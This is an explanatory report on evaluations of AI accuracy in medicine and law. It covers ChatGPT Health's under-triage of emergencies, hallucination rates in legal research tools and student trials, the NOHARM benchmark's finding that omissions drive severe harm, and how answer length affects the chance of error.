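ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises users on how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it for *under-triage*, which means recommending less urgent care than a patient needs. The test used 30 scenarios written by clinicians. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and medical history and another that added findings such as blood test results.

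For each version, the researchers wrote 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race and sex, or whether a relative had played down the symptoms. This produced 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four recommendations, from monitoring the problem at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Three physicians independently decided which recommendations were right.

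In the main test, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, or 52%. The result depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose:

| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes | 32 | 5 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (extra test) | 128 | 0 |

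Including the extra test would reduce the under-triage rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage is a good estimate for emergencies in general, because each comes from a few scenarios repeated with small changes. The asthma result is still worrying because the same mistake appeared in almost every variant.

Sometimes ChatGPT Health included the relevant information and still made the mistake. In explaining one asthma recommendation, it noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised and called this an early sign of poor ventilation, but it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The explanation would have met a criterion that only required mentioning the warning sign, even though the recommendation could have delayed care the patient urgently needed.

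Extra information in the question didn't reliably help either. Adding test results and examination findings raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, mostly by reducing unnecessary referrals. But under-triage of emergencies rose from 47% to 56%, although a difference that small could be due to chance. In one scenario, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. A crisis helpline banner appeared in all 16 responses when the question described only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results.

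ChatGPT Health also recommended too much care in 65% of responses to clear non-urgent cases, though it sent none of those patients to an emergency department. When the physicians considered two levels of care reasonable, only 3 of 480 responses fell below the lowest safe level.

The forced-choice format may have made the system look worse than it would in ordinary use. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that it excludes the conditional advice a chatbot might give in conversation, such as going to hospital if an inhaler doesn't work. The format may also help explain the gap between this study's results and the 0.4% urgent-error rate that OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking. A conditional answer could satisfy a HealthBench criterion about informing the user, but it isn't one of the four recommendations allowed in this study. The two tests also used different cases and may have used different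 models.

In the study's published *Peer Review File*, a referee called the design and analysis rigorous but thought the missed emergencies probably reflected the distribution of cases in the training data. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that the decisive test will be performance in real-world triage, where he thinks human clinicians are currently better.

Results for AI triage tools in primary care are less alarming. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, and none of the studies reported a serious adverse event attributable to the tools. The lowest rate may come from a stricter definition that counted only harmful under-triage. The rates also cover patients with all kinds of complaints, so a tool with a low overall rate could still miss a large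 share of the few emergencies among them. In one of the studies, 14 of 126 assessments were under-triaged, but none involved life-threatening symptoms.

### Comparing one generation with the next

Doctors found unsafe advice in 13.5% of GPT-4o's answers in late 2024, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 52% of its responses to them in early 2026. The first figure comes from everyday questions, many about minor complaints, and the second from two emergencies in which the model had to choose from fixed options, so the figures don't show that OpenAI's products became more dangerous. Among the studies here, only OpenAI's apply the same harm metric to several generations of models, and they mostly show improvement.

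The number of unsafe answers could rise even if the rate falls, because people may ask more questions. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for questions about health and wellness. If each person received one answer and 1% of those answers were unsafe, there would be more than 2.3 million unsafe answers a week.

OpenAI also says there that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognizing when someone may need urgent care. Repeating the asthma scenarios with a newer model would be a simple way to check this. Draelos and colleagues plan to publish their questions, the chatbots' answers and the doctors' ratings, which would allow a similar comparison for everyday advice. The same doctors would have to rate the old and new answers together, without knowing which were which, because a new panel might be stricter or more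 lenient than the first.

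## Do legal research tools that answer more fully invent less law?

Some do. In a 2024 test, LexisNexis's research tool answered more questions than either of two Thomson Reuters tools and hallucinated no more often than the one with the lower hallucination rate. But in a later trial with law students, the AI model that improved their work the most also led to the most hallucinations.

Legal research tools can invent material, such as court cases that never happened. They can also cite a real case for something the court never decided, and a lawyer has to read the case to notice.

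### Checking the law and the citation

*Hallucination-Free?* covers three commercial products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. All three use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a library of legal documents and a language model writes an answer from the best matches. The researchers, from Stanford and Yale, also put the same questions to GPT-4 without document search.

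The researchers registered their 202 questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't choose questions to fit the results. Eighty were about general law, including practice questions for the bar exam. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts about a case, and 22 rested on a false premise. One of these 22 asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.

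The researchers graded the answers by hand, first for whether the law was correct and then for whether the citations supported it:

| Statement of the law | Citations | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Support the main points | Accurate |
| Correct | Missing for a main point | Incomplete |
| Correct | Don't support the point they are cited for | Hallucinated |
| Contains anything false | Not graded | Hallucinated |
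| No answer, or an irrelevant one | Not graded | Incomplete |

A fourth grader marked 48 of the answers again and agreed with the original label 85% of the time.

An answer that leaves out part of what the user needs but says nothing false counts as correct, not "incomplete." The measure therefore shows how often a tool gives an answer with sources, not how much of the required content it includes. A single false statement is enough for an answer to be labeled a hallucination, even if the statement has no bearing on the question. Ten questions asked for a case citation in the standard legal format, and an answer that left out the court could count as a hallucination.

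### Lexis+ AI beats Westlaw on both measures

The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4 hallucinated often but left few answers incomplete. Ask Practical Law hallucinated much less overall because it left most answers incomplete, as with the models that abstain from factual questions. When it did give a full answer, it hallucinated about as often as GPT-4. It searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, so it often had nothing relevant to work from. GPT-4 was more willing to answer partly because it was instructed not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary".

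Lexis+ AI did better than Westlaw on both measures, so a legal tool can answer more questions without hallucinating more. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, with the same chance of an error per word, its rate in the last column would have been about 31% instead of 21%. Westlaw's rate was 44%, so length can account for a little under half of the gap between them. Length doesn't explain Ask Practical Law's rate, since its answers were the shortest, at 175 words.

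The researchers also compared the answers with the documents the tools had retrieved to find the likely causes of each hallucination. Poor searches contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, or about 16 and 13 answers. Faulty reasoning about the documents contributed to about 10 of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 40 of Westlaw's. Westlaw was therefore about as good as Lexis+ AI at finding the right documents but much worse at using them, so a better search engine would have done little to close the gap.

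Twenty questions asked for well-established rules, such as the four factors that decide whether copying is "fair use". Westlaw hallucinated on nine of them, GPT-4 on one and Lexis+ AI on none. Westlaw searches a law library, while GPT-4 relied on its training data, which probably included these rules many times. Twenty questions are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that retrieval can add errors to answers a model would get right without it.

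### Real cases, wrong law

Some errors came from leaving out a crucial fact. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made unauthorized camping on state land a crime and cited a real decision of the state's supreme court, but didn't mention that the court had struck down the law in that decision. Checking only that the citation was real would not have caught this error.

Westlaw sometimes based a statement on an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the product writes its answer first, then adds citations and suppresses any that Westlaw's own database flags as bad law. If so, the filter makes the list of citations look better but leaves the false statement in place, and it removes the citation that would have helped a lawyer find the mistake.

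LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had advertised their products as avoiding hallucinations, but didn't always mean the same thing by the word. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", which can be true if every link leads to a real document, even if the answer misdescribes it. The study's totals don't separate invented cases from real ones that a tool misdescribed, so they don't measure how often the companies broke their narrower promises.

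### The dispute over the Thomson Reuters tools

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law and left out Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reported complaints that this was unfair. Thomson Reuters said Ask Practical Law wasn't meant for researching cases and statutes, and that the Westlaw product was "the right tool for this work". Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that the company had refused three requests for access to that product.

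The critics had a point, because the study had quoted a Thomson Reuters executive as saying that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero", but he was talking about the Westlaw product, which the study had not yet tested. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to that product, and they added the results at the end of May, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*.

On the same 202 questions, the Westlaw product gave 85 accurate answers and 66 hallucinated ones, compared with 40 and 34 for Ask Practical Law. Thomson Reuters was right that its main research tool would answer more questions accurately, but it also gave nearly twice as many hallucinated answers.

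LexisNexis also objected, saying that its own analysis had found a much lower rate, that the researchers used a wider definition of hallucination, and that it had released an improved version in late April, just after the test. The results therefore describe the products in spring 2024. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult questions, so the percentages don't show how often lawyers see a hallucination in everyday use.

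### Law students with and without AI

A lawyer can correct a tool's mistakes before anyone relies on them, so errors in finished work may be rarer than errors in the tool's answers. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested finished work in a randomized trial in which law students completed six assignments, such as writing a client email, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit). Each student did two assignments without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a legal research tool with retrieval.

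*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), which reported an earlier trial, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. In the later trial, both tools improved the overall quality of work on four of the six assignments. The figures below come from a March 2025 draft of the later study, which had 127 students, as reported in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) and *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from vLex, which then owned Vincent AI.

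| Students used | Quality gain on those four assignments | Hallucinations in all the work |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | (baseline) | 4 |
| Vincent AI | 8% to 15% | 3 |
| o1-preview | 10% to 28% | 11 |

Students produced better work with o1-preview than with no AI, but also more hallucinations. Vincent AI improved their work less and did not increase hallucinations. These counts are very small, however: 11 hallucinations with o1-preview, 4 with no AI and 3 with Vincent AI. Since 127 students did two assignments under each condition, that is about four hallucinations per 100 assignments with o1-preview and one or two per 100 otherwise. If o1-preview had no effect on hallucinations, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would still occur about 12% of the time. The press release also claimed that Vincent AI hallucinated less than humans, but 3 against 4 is no evidence of that.

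The quality score only loosely measures coverage. *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) reports that the researchers graded accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism. Most of the improvement was in the last three, and evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was only mixed. The result closest to better coverage was o1-preview's deeper legal analysis in three of the six assignments.

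Retrieval is a plausible reason for the difference in hallucinations. Without a search, a model has to produce a case's name and holding from memory, which is unreliable for obscure cases, as it is for birthdays that appear only once in the training text. A tool with retrieval can copy the name from a document, and the student can open that document to check. The results for o1-preview are consistent with this explanation, since it clearly improved accuracy only when students had to analyse a single document that came with the assignment, which gave the model its source.

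The trial can't prove that retrieval was responsible, because the two tools differed in other ways. Vincent AI also supplied ready-made prompts, and o1-preview's deeper analysis may have given it more chances to make mistakes. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest combining retrieval with a reasoning model, which could bring the benefits of both. Westlaw's reasoning errors are a reason to test this combination before assuming it works.

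The published abstract has the same main findings but more cautious wording on hallucinations: Vincent AI "avoids introducing more hallucinations". OpenAI and vLex did not fund the trial but provided free access to their products.

### One score for errors and omissions

Evaluations of newer tools don't always count errors separately. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI systems, published its first legal report in February 2025 and gave each product one percentage per task. Vals AI's *Vincent AI* (2025) lists a score of 72.7% for answering questions about documents, against 70.1% for lawyers. The score doesn't show whether the remaining 27.3% was missing, wrong or invented.

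For *VLAIR* (2025), Vals AI's October report on legal research, law firms supplied about 200 questions with model answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them. Three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%.

Half of that score is for accuracy, which graders marked from 0 to 3. An answer loses points for both errors and omissions. A substantively wrong answer gets 0, the same as no answer, so a tool loses nothing by guessing instead of declining to answer. Another 40% is for citations, where an answer with no citations gets the same 0 as one whose citations don't support it. The final 10% is for presentation. A tool could raise its total by adding missing exceptions and sources while inventing just as much law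 as before.

The lawyers had the lowest average score but fewer zeros than the AI products. Vals AI attributes this to short answers that were often right but left out parts of the model answer. The lawyers scored 18% on a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofits, while the AI products scored 80% to 100%, largely because the lawyers didn't explain the exceptions. That low score is fair for a client who needs the exceptions, but someone who cares most about avoiding a completely wrong answer might prefer the lawyers. Some zeros came from technical failures in which a product returned nothing, so the number of zeros isn't an exact count of errors.

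The Vals AI report can't show whether the tools in *Hallucination-Free?* have improved, because it doesn't include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) says that at least one major company took part but then didn't want its results published. Companies with poor results have the most reason to withdraw, so the published scores may make legal AI as a whole look better than it is. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer.

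Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that in a later trial by Schwarcz and others, AI improved the overall performance of about 100 students by nearly 60%. That is a much larger gain than in the first trial, but it is similarly limited as evidence on hallucinations, because overall performance doesn't show whether the number of invented sources rose or fell.

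### Invented cases in court

Court records show some of the harm these errors cause. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* reports that Damien Charlotin's database of judicial decisions involving AI-hallucinated material had more than 1,700 entries by July 2026. Clio, which now sells Vincent AI, also reports $145,000 in court sanctions for AI misuse in the first quarter of 2026. A single penalty against an Oregon lawyer accounted for $109,700 of that, so the total is a poor guide to the usual penalty.

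The number of known cases has grown quickly. In October 2025, Vals AI reported over 370 worldwide, counting only those involving legal practitioners. Charlotin's database also includes people who represent themselves, so comparing the two totals would exaggerate the growth.

Even a consistent count couldn't show whether AI tools are becoming more or less reliable. The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

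recorded cases = filings prepared with AI × share that contain an invention when filed × share of those that a court identifies and the database records

Suppose lawyers and litigants prepare 100,000 filings with AI in one year, 1% of them contain an invented case, and 20% of those end up in the database. That makes 200 entries for the year. Two years later, they prepare a million filings with AI and only 0.5% contain an invented case, but judges are more alert, so 30% of those end up in the database. That makes 1,500 entries, more than seven times as many, although the error rate has halved.

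The second term depends on people as well as tools. An invented case reaches a court only if nobody checks it first, so a more reliable tool could lead to more careless filing if users stop checking. The database is also likely to miss many errors of the kind *Hallucination-Free?* reports. A judge who searches for an invented case will find that it doesn't exist, but a real case with a misdescribed ruling looks normal until someone reads it. Errors in contracts and private advice may never reach a judge.

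The database is good evidence that hallucinations have caused trouble for lawyers, clients and courts, and that the damage continued into 2026. To estimate a rate, researchers would need a random sample of filings, with every citation checked and a record of any AI tools the writers used. Some courts may already collect part of that information, since by May 2024 more than 25 US federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI.

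## When is leaving something out the greater harm?

Leaving something out is the greater harm when a patient urgently needs the missing step and nobody else supplies it. In a large test of AI advice on real medical cases, omissions made up more than 80% of the errors that could have caused severe harm, so an answer with no false statements can still be dangerous. In an earlier version of the test, however, systems with more complete advice were barely safer overall. These findings are compatible because a few omissions cause most of the harm, while a completeness score mostly counts the others.

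### Building NOHARM

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built the NOHARM test (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. They began with 16,399 consultations, filtered out older ones and those without a reply, and picked 149 candidates. Every specialist who reviewed a case had to approve it. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, with details changed so that nobody could identify the patients.

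The next step was to list what a doctor might do in each case. The researchers asked eight language models for both good and bad recommendations, which produced 17,278 options. Merging the duplicates left 4,249, or about 42 per case, including tests, medicines, referrals and advice to the patient. Three physicians independently rated every option, for a total of 12,747 ratings. The scale runs from 1 to 9 and covers both kinds of error:

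| Rating | Meaning | Possible harm from the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | The doctor should do it | Severe, moderate or mild harm if left out |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None counted |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The doctor should not do it | Mild, moderate or severe harm if done |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it drops to a lower tier. For options that should or should not be done, the three ratings fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time.

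The AI system under test reads the case and writes a plan in its own words, without access to this list. A model judge picks out the actions in the plan and matches them to the list, and a second model reviews the matches. The judge agreed with physicians about as closely as the physicians agreed with one another (kappa of 0.80 versus 0.78).

### Two plans for one patient

The December 2025 version of NOHARM gave each system three scores. In simplified form, they are:

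- Safety = 1 − (weighted total of errors ÷ cap), where any total above the cap counts as equal to it
- Completeness = appropriate actions recommended ÷ all appropriate actions
- Restraint = appropriate actions recommended ÷ all actions recommended

Completeness is a form of recall, and Restraint is a form of precision. Safety counts both omissions and wrong recommendations, weighting mild errors by 1, moderate errors by 5 and severe errors by 25.

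The July 2026 version has a single main score, a severity-weighted F1. It uses the formulas for precision, recall and F1 from the start of this report, but weights each action 1, 8 or 24 according to its severity. An action that the plan only partly covers gets half credit, and very long plans lose some recall. Any severe error reduces the score for the whole case to zero.

The instructions in ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, which hosts the benchmark, include a sample case of a patient who had a severe reaction to nivolumab, a cancer drug. The sample answer advises an urgent referral to an allergist and no further doses until the allergist agrees. The rest of this example, including the ratings, is invented:

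| Possible action | Rating | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the next dose until an allergist clears it | 9 | | ✓ |
| Refer urgently to an allergist | 8 | ✓ | ✓ |
| Record the reaction in the patient's chart | 7 | ✓ | |
| Ask about reactions to other drugs | 7 | ✓ | |
| Book a follow-up visit | 7 | ✓ | |
| Order a chest scan | 3 | | ✓ |

Under the two versions' formulas, the plans score as follows:

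| Score | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4/5 = 80% | 2/5 = 40% |
| Restraint | 4/4 = 100% | 2/3 = 67% |
| Safety, with the cap set at 25 | 1 − 25/25 = 0% | 1 − 4/25 = 84% |
| Severity-weighted recall | 11/35 = 31% | 32/35 = 91% |
| Severity-weighted precision | 11/11 = 100% | 32/33 = 97% |
| Severity-weighted F1 | 48%, cut to 0% | 94% |

By a simple count, Plan A is twice as complete as Plan B and recommends nothing inappropriate. But it omits the instruction to hold the next dose, so a doctor who followed only the plan could give the patient the same drug again. Plan B omits three minor steps and recommends an unnecessary scan, but these four mild errors together weigh less than one moderate error.

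### A blank page is the most dangerous answer

For the July 2026 version, Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. They also added ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks. Following a system's advice directly could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Recall was worse than precision for nearly every system, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors.

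The researchers also scored an imaginary system that recommends nothing. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any real system. Yet it would get a perfect score on a simple count of errors in the text, because it makes no false claims. But in the other 63% of cases, the patient could have gone without any of the listed actions and faced no severe harm by the raters' standard.

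The method may inflate the share attributed to omissions. Every required action is on the list, so the judge can detect when one is missing. A dangerous recommendation that isn't on the list doesn't count, and the list came from the suggestions of eight models, none newer than GPT-5. HealthBench's rubrics have the same gap. The judge may also record an omission when a plan implies an action without stating it.

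These biases would have to be very large to reverse the result. If 80 of every 100 severe errors found are omissions and 20 are wrong recommendations, the test would have to miss another 60 severe wrong recommendations, or three for every one found, for the two kinds to be equally common.

### Why completeness barely predicted safety

In the December 2025 version, the correlation between Completeness and Safety across 176 models and combinations of models was only 0.16, so differences in one accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the other. The correlation should be stronger if omissions cause most severe harm, because more complete advice would then be much safer.

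This is partly because of the weights. Completeness counts recording a reaction the same as stopping the drug that caused it, while Safety weights a severe omission 25 times as heavily as a mild one. A system can therefore add many minor steps and barely improve its Safety score. All-or-nothing scoring, in which a case counts as complete only if no appropriate action is missing, would hide even more, because Plans A and B would both score zero although only one is dangerous.

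The cap on each case weakens the link further. Plan A's severe omission already puts its Safety at zero. If the plan also left out the referral, its Completeness would fall from 80% to 60%, but its Safety would stay at zero. Likewise, a system could fill in all the smaller gaps in its worst plans without improving its Safety.

More complete systems also tended to recommend more things that the patient didn't need (Restraint and Completeness correlated at −0.69). Safety was highest at a middling level of Restraint. Very restrained systems left out necessary care, and very unrestrained ones added harmful care.

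With a curve like that, a correlation can fail to show a real effect. Suppose three systems have Completeness of 30%, 60% and 90%, and Safety of 50%, 80% and 50%. The correlation is zero, but the first system would be much safer if it recommended as much as the second.

The number of recommendations wasn't a good guide to harm either, since it didn't correlate with the number of harmful errors in the December results. The best models did better largely because they left out fewer tests and pieces of advice whose absence could cause severe harm.

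A coverage score that accounts for severity should therefore track safety much more closely, and the July 2026 results suggest that it does. The systems' ranking by severity-weighted F1 was almost the reverse of their ranking by severe-error rate (rank correlation −0.96). Part of this correlation is automatic, because a severe error sets a case's score to zero, but the F1 ranking was nearly identical without that rule.

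However, the comparison with 0.16 doesn't isolate the effect of weighting, because F1 includes precision as well as recall and the two versions tested different systems. The 176 entries in the December analysis also weren't independent, because many were combinations of the same models.

The weights are debatable. Wu and colleagues chose those in the July version because they kept the rankings stable. That stability means the order of the systems doesn't depend much on the exact numbers, but it isn't evidence that a severe error does 24 times as much damage as a mild one.

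### Telling a model to recommend more

Correlations between systems can't show what would happen if one system recommended more. For the December version, the researchers tested this directly with an "Avoider" prompt, which pushed models to recommend less, and a "Maximizer" prompt, which pushed them to recommend more. Recommending more made GPT-5 safer and Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe.

The inverted U may explain these results. OpenAI's models generally leaned towards Restraint at the expense of both Safety and Completeness, so GPT-5 had useful things left to add. Gemini 2.5 Flash may already have been near or past the curve's peak. Two models are too few to confirm the curve, but they show that the same kind of instruction can have opposite effects on harm.

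The July version has a similar result. Prompts that encouraged complete recommendations improved the general-purpose models but made the clinical tools worse. The clinical tools were already the safest systems in the test, so they probably had fewer serious gaps to fill.

Adding a second model can improve a plan without simply making it longer. In the December version, one model wrote the plan and others reviewed it, with instructions to revise it to avoid harm. The odds of reaching the top quarter for Safety were 5.9 times as high for these teams as for a single model. Among teams of three, those with more varied models did better on Safety, Completeness and Restraint, so the trade-off between Completeness and Restraint is not fixed. But according to the July version, combining models without regard to their order or relative strength can make the advice worse.

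### What doctors did with the AI's advice

Doctors leave things out too. In the December version, ten physicians answered some of the cases. They scored lower on Completeness than the average model and lower on Safety than the best model, but their Restraint scores were no different.

The July version added a randomized study of 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each wrote plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions:

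- conventional resources, such as internet searches and medical reference works, with no AI tools
- a chat window with GPT-5.4
- any resource the physician wanted, including AI

Each physician worked under all three conditions, so the study could compare each physician's work with and without AI. The order of the conditions varied between physicians. The same judge scored all 606 plans using the same rubrics.

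Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources. Wu and colleagues call the gains modest, and the physicians with AI still scored below leading models working alone. Some physicians didn't use the AI at all. The gap between those who used it and those who didn't was larger, but that comparison wasn't randomized. Physicians may have used the AI for particular kinds of cases, or those who used it may have differed in skill from those who didn't.

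Conversations with the AI were short, averaging 1.8 exchanges, and physicians who sent more messages didn't do better. The researchers compared what GPT-5.4 suggested with what the physicians wrote in 222 physician-case interactions. Physicians often left out appropriate actions that the AI had suggested, but they also included some that it had missed. A plan that combined the physician's work with the AI's valuable suggestions would have scored higher than either alone.

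That combined score is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast, because the researchers knew from the rubric which suggestions were valuable, whereas a physician has to pick them out from the rest. Still, a more complete answer from the AI solved only part of the problem for these physicians. Even when the AI points out something missing, the omission can still affect the patient if the physician doesn't add the missing item to the plan.

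### Harm compared with what?

Whether an omission is a harm depends on what would have happened without the AI. If a doctor already intends to hold the next dose of nivolumab, Plan A's failure to mention it does no harm. If the doctor hadn't thought of it, the patient is no worse off than without the AI. A wrong recommendation, however, can make a patient worse off than doing nothing. On this view, NOHARM measures how far advice falls short of good care, and calling every shortfall "harm" overstates the damage an AI system causes.

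The objection is weaker when people rely on the advice. A doctor who takes Plan A as complete may stop looking or not ask a specialist. A patient reassured by a chatbot may not see a doctor. In these cases, the incomplete answer replaces something better, so the omission does make the patient worse off. In favour of AI advice, Wu and colleagues note that where specialists are scarce, the realistic alternative may be no specialist advice, which has its own dangers.

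NOHARM can't show how much damage either kind of error does, because no patient received the recommended care. It uses expert opinion in place of patient outcomes. The raters agreed closely, so the scores are consistent, but three specialists can share the same mistaken belief, and the ratings reflect how academic medical centres practise.

The scoring also treats actions as largely independent. The raters could mark some links, such as two antibiotics being equally good alternatives, but real treatment has more complicated ones. Two medicines that are each appropriate alone may be dangerous together, or a test may be useful only before treatment starts. A plan that covers all the right actions in the wrong order could score too high.

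The results also depend on the choice of cases, which were outpatient problems that a primary care doctor found puzzling enough to ask for help with. The researchers looked for clinically significant cases. Omissions probably do less damage in routine visits, where many patients would recover without treatment. The results also may not apply to patients in hospital.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged two emergencies in about half of its responses, which is some evidence from outside NOHARM that doing too little can be the main danger. Other tools can err toward caution, as Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found when they examined the triage advice of an AI tool for doctors in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*.

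Extra caution costs money, but NOHARM doesn't count that cost because its raters considered only medical harm to the patient. Cheng (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals recommended by models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. The difference in cost doesn't show how many of the additional tests were unnecessary. If the models were catching what physicians tend to miss, some of that money would be well spent.

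## Why can coverage rise while harm does not fall?

Adding required content to an answer doesn't remove the errors already in it, and can add new ones. Evaluators can list what an answer should contain but not everything that could be wrong with it, and the worst errors are too rare to change an average much. Developers also tend to get more of whatever they reward. In some cases, though, errors have fallen but the figures don't show it.

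### More claims, more chances

Suppose each claim in an answer has a 0.5% chance of being a serious error, independently of the others. The chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one is:

1 − 0.995ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 0.5% chance of containing a serious error, 4.9% of 10-claim answers and 14.0% of 30-claim answers will contain at least one. To keep the longer answers at 4.9%, a model would have to cut its error rate per claim by two-thirds, to about 0.17%. If it only halved the rate, 7.2% of the longer answers would contain a serious error, so users would still see more such answers than they did with the shorter ones.

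The formula overstates the danger if errors cluster, because the same number of errors then falls in fewer answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) reports strong clustering in 16 small models given requests that each combined five questions on one topic. The models got the next answer right 57% of the time after four right answers in a row, and 24% of the time after three wrong answers in a row. Some of this probably reflects how well the models knew each topic, since half the topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed. A model that knows a topic well will get several answers right without one causing the next.

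In other results, errors are closer to independent of each other. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), which checks answers against source documents, reports that an unfaithful sentence barely predicted whether the next one would also be unfaithful.

Success can also fall faster than the formula predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a test of AI agents, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. It should then have completed 33.0% (0.758⁴) of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. This was probably not the general pattern, since the ten models tested averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, compared with the roughly 34% that the formula gives when applied to the short-task average.

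### Running out of facts

The formula also assumes that the thirtieth claim is as reliable as the first. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested this by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. A program checked each fact against Wikipedia, then against Google results if Wikipedia didn't support it. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

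These declines matter more than their size suggests because they add to the effect of length. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography has five times as many facts as a 100-word one and nearly nine times as many unsupported ones. About 10.5% of the facts in the extra 400 words are unsupported, compared with 5.5% in the short version.

Zhao and colleagues then tested three explanations:

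- **Early errors cause later ones.** They put errors into the opening sentence, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and let GPT-4o continue. The rest of the biography was about as accurate as before (91.2%, compared with 90.8%).
- **A long text is harder to continue accurately.** GPT-4o wrote a 200-word section on each person's career after a section on their early life. The career section was 92.5% accurate when the earlier section had 100 words and 92.3% when it had about 400.
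- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** They compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. Covering two parts was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate.

Only the third explanation held up. GPT-4o seems to use its most reliable facts first and then add less reliable ones, much as a model that answers more questions moves on to those it is less sure about. The experiments used one model from 2024, working from memory. A model that can look up more facts may not run out of reliable ones so soon.

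Errors do spread in other kinds of task. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, gave more than 50 models tasks with exactly one correct output, such as multiplying matrices or replacing each letter in a DNA sequence with its partner. In the DNA task, they altered earlier letters in a model's answer and had it rewrite the next letter. Adding errors made the next letter less likely to be right, and correcting errors helped less than adding them hurt. Length had a separate effect, 95% of which came within the first 67 letters. The two studies may disagree because getting a birth date wrong doesn't make a model more likely to get a film title wrong, whereas a model working through a long sequence can lose its place.

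The order of the content also affects accuracy. When Obaid ul Islam and colleagues combined five questions in one request, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first question to 30.1% for the fifth. The later questions may have been harder, but nearly all the models also did worse on the combined request than on the same questions asked one at a time.

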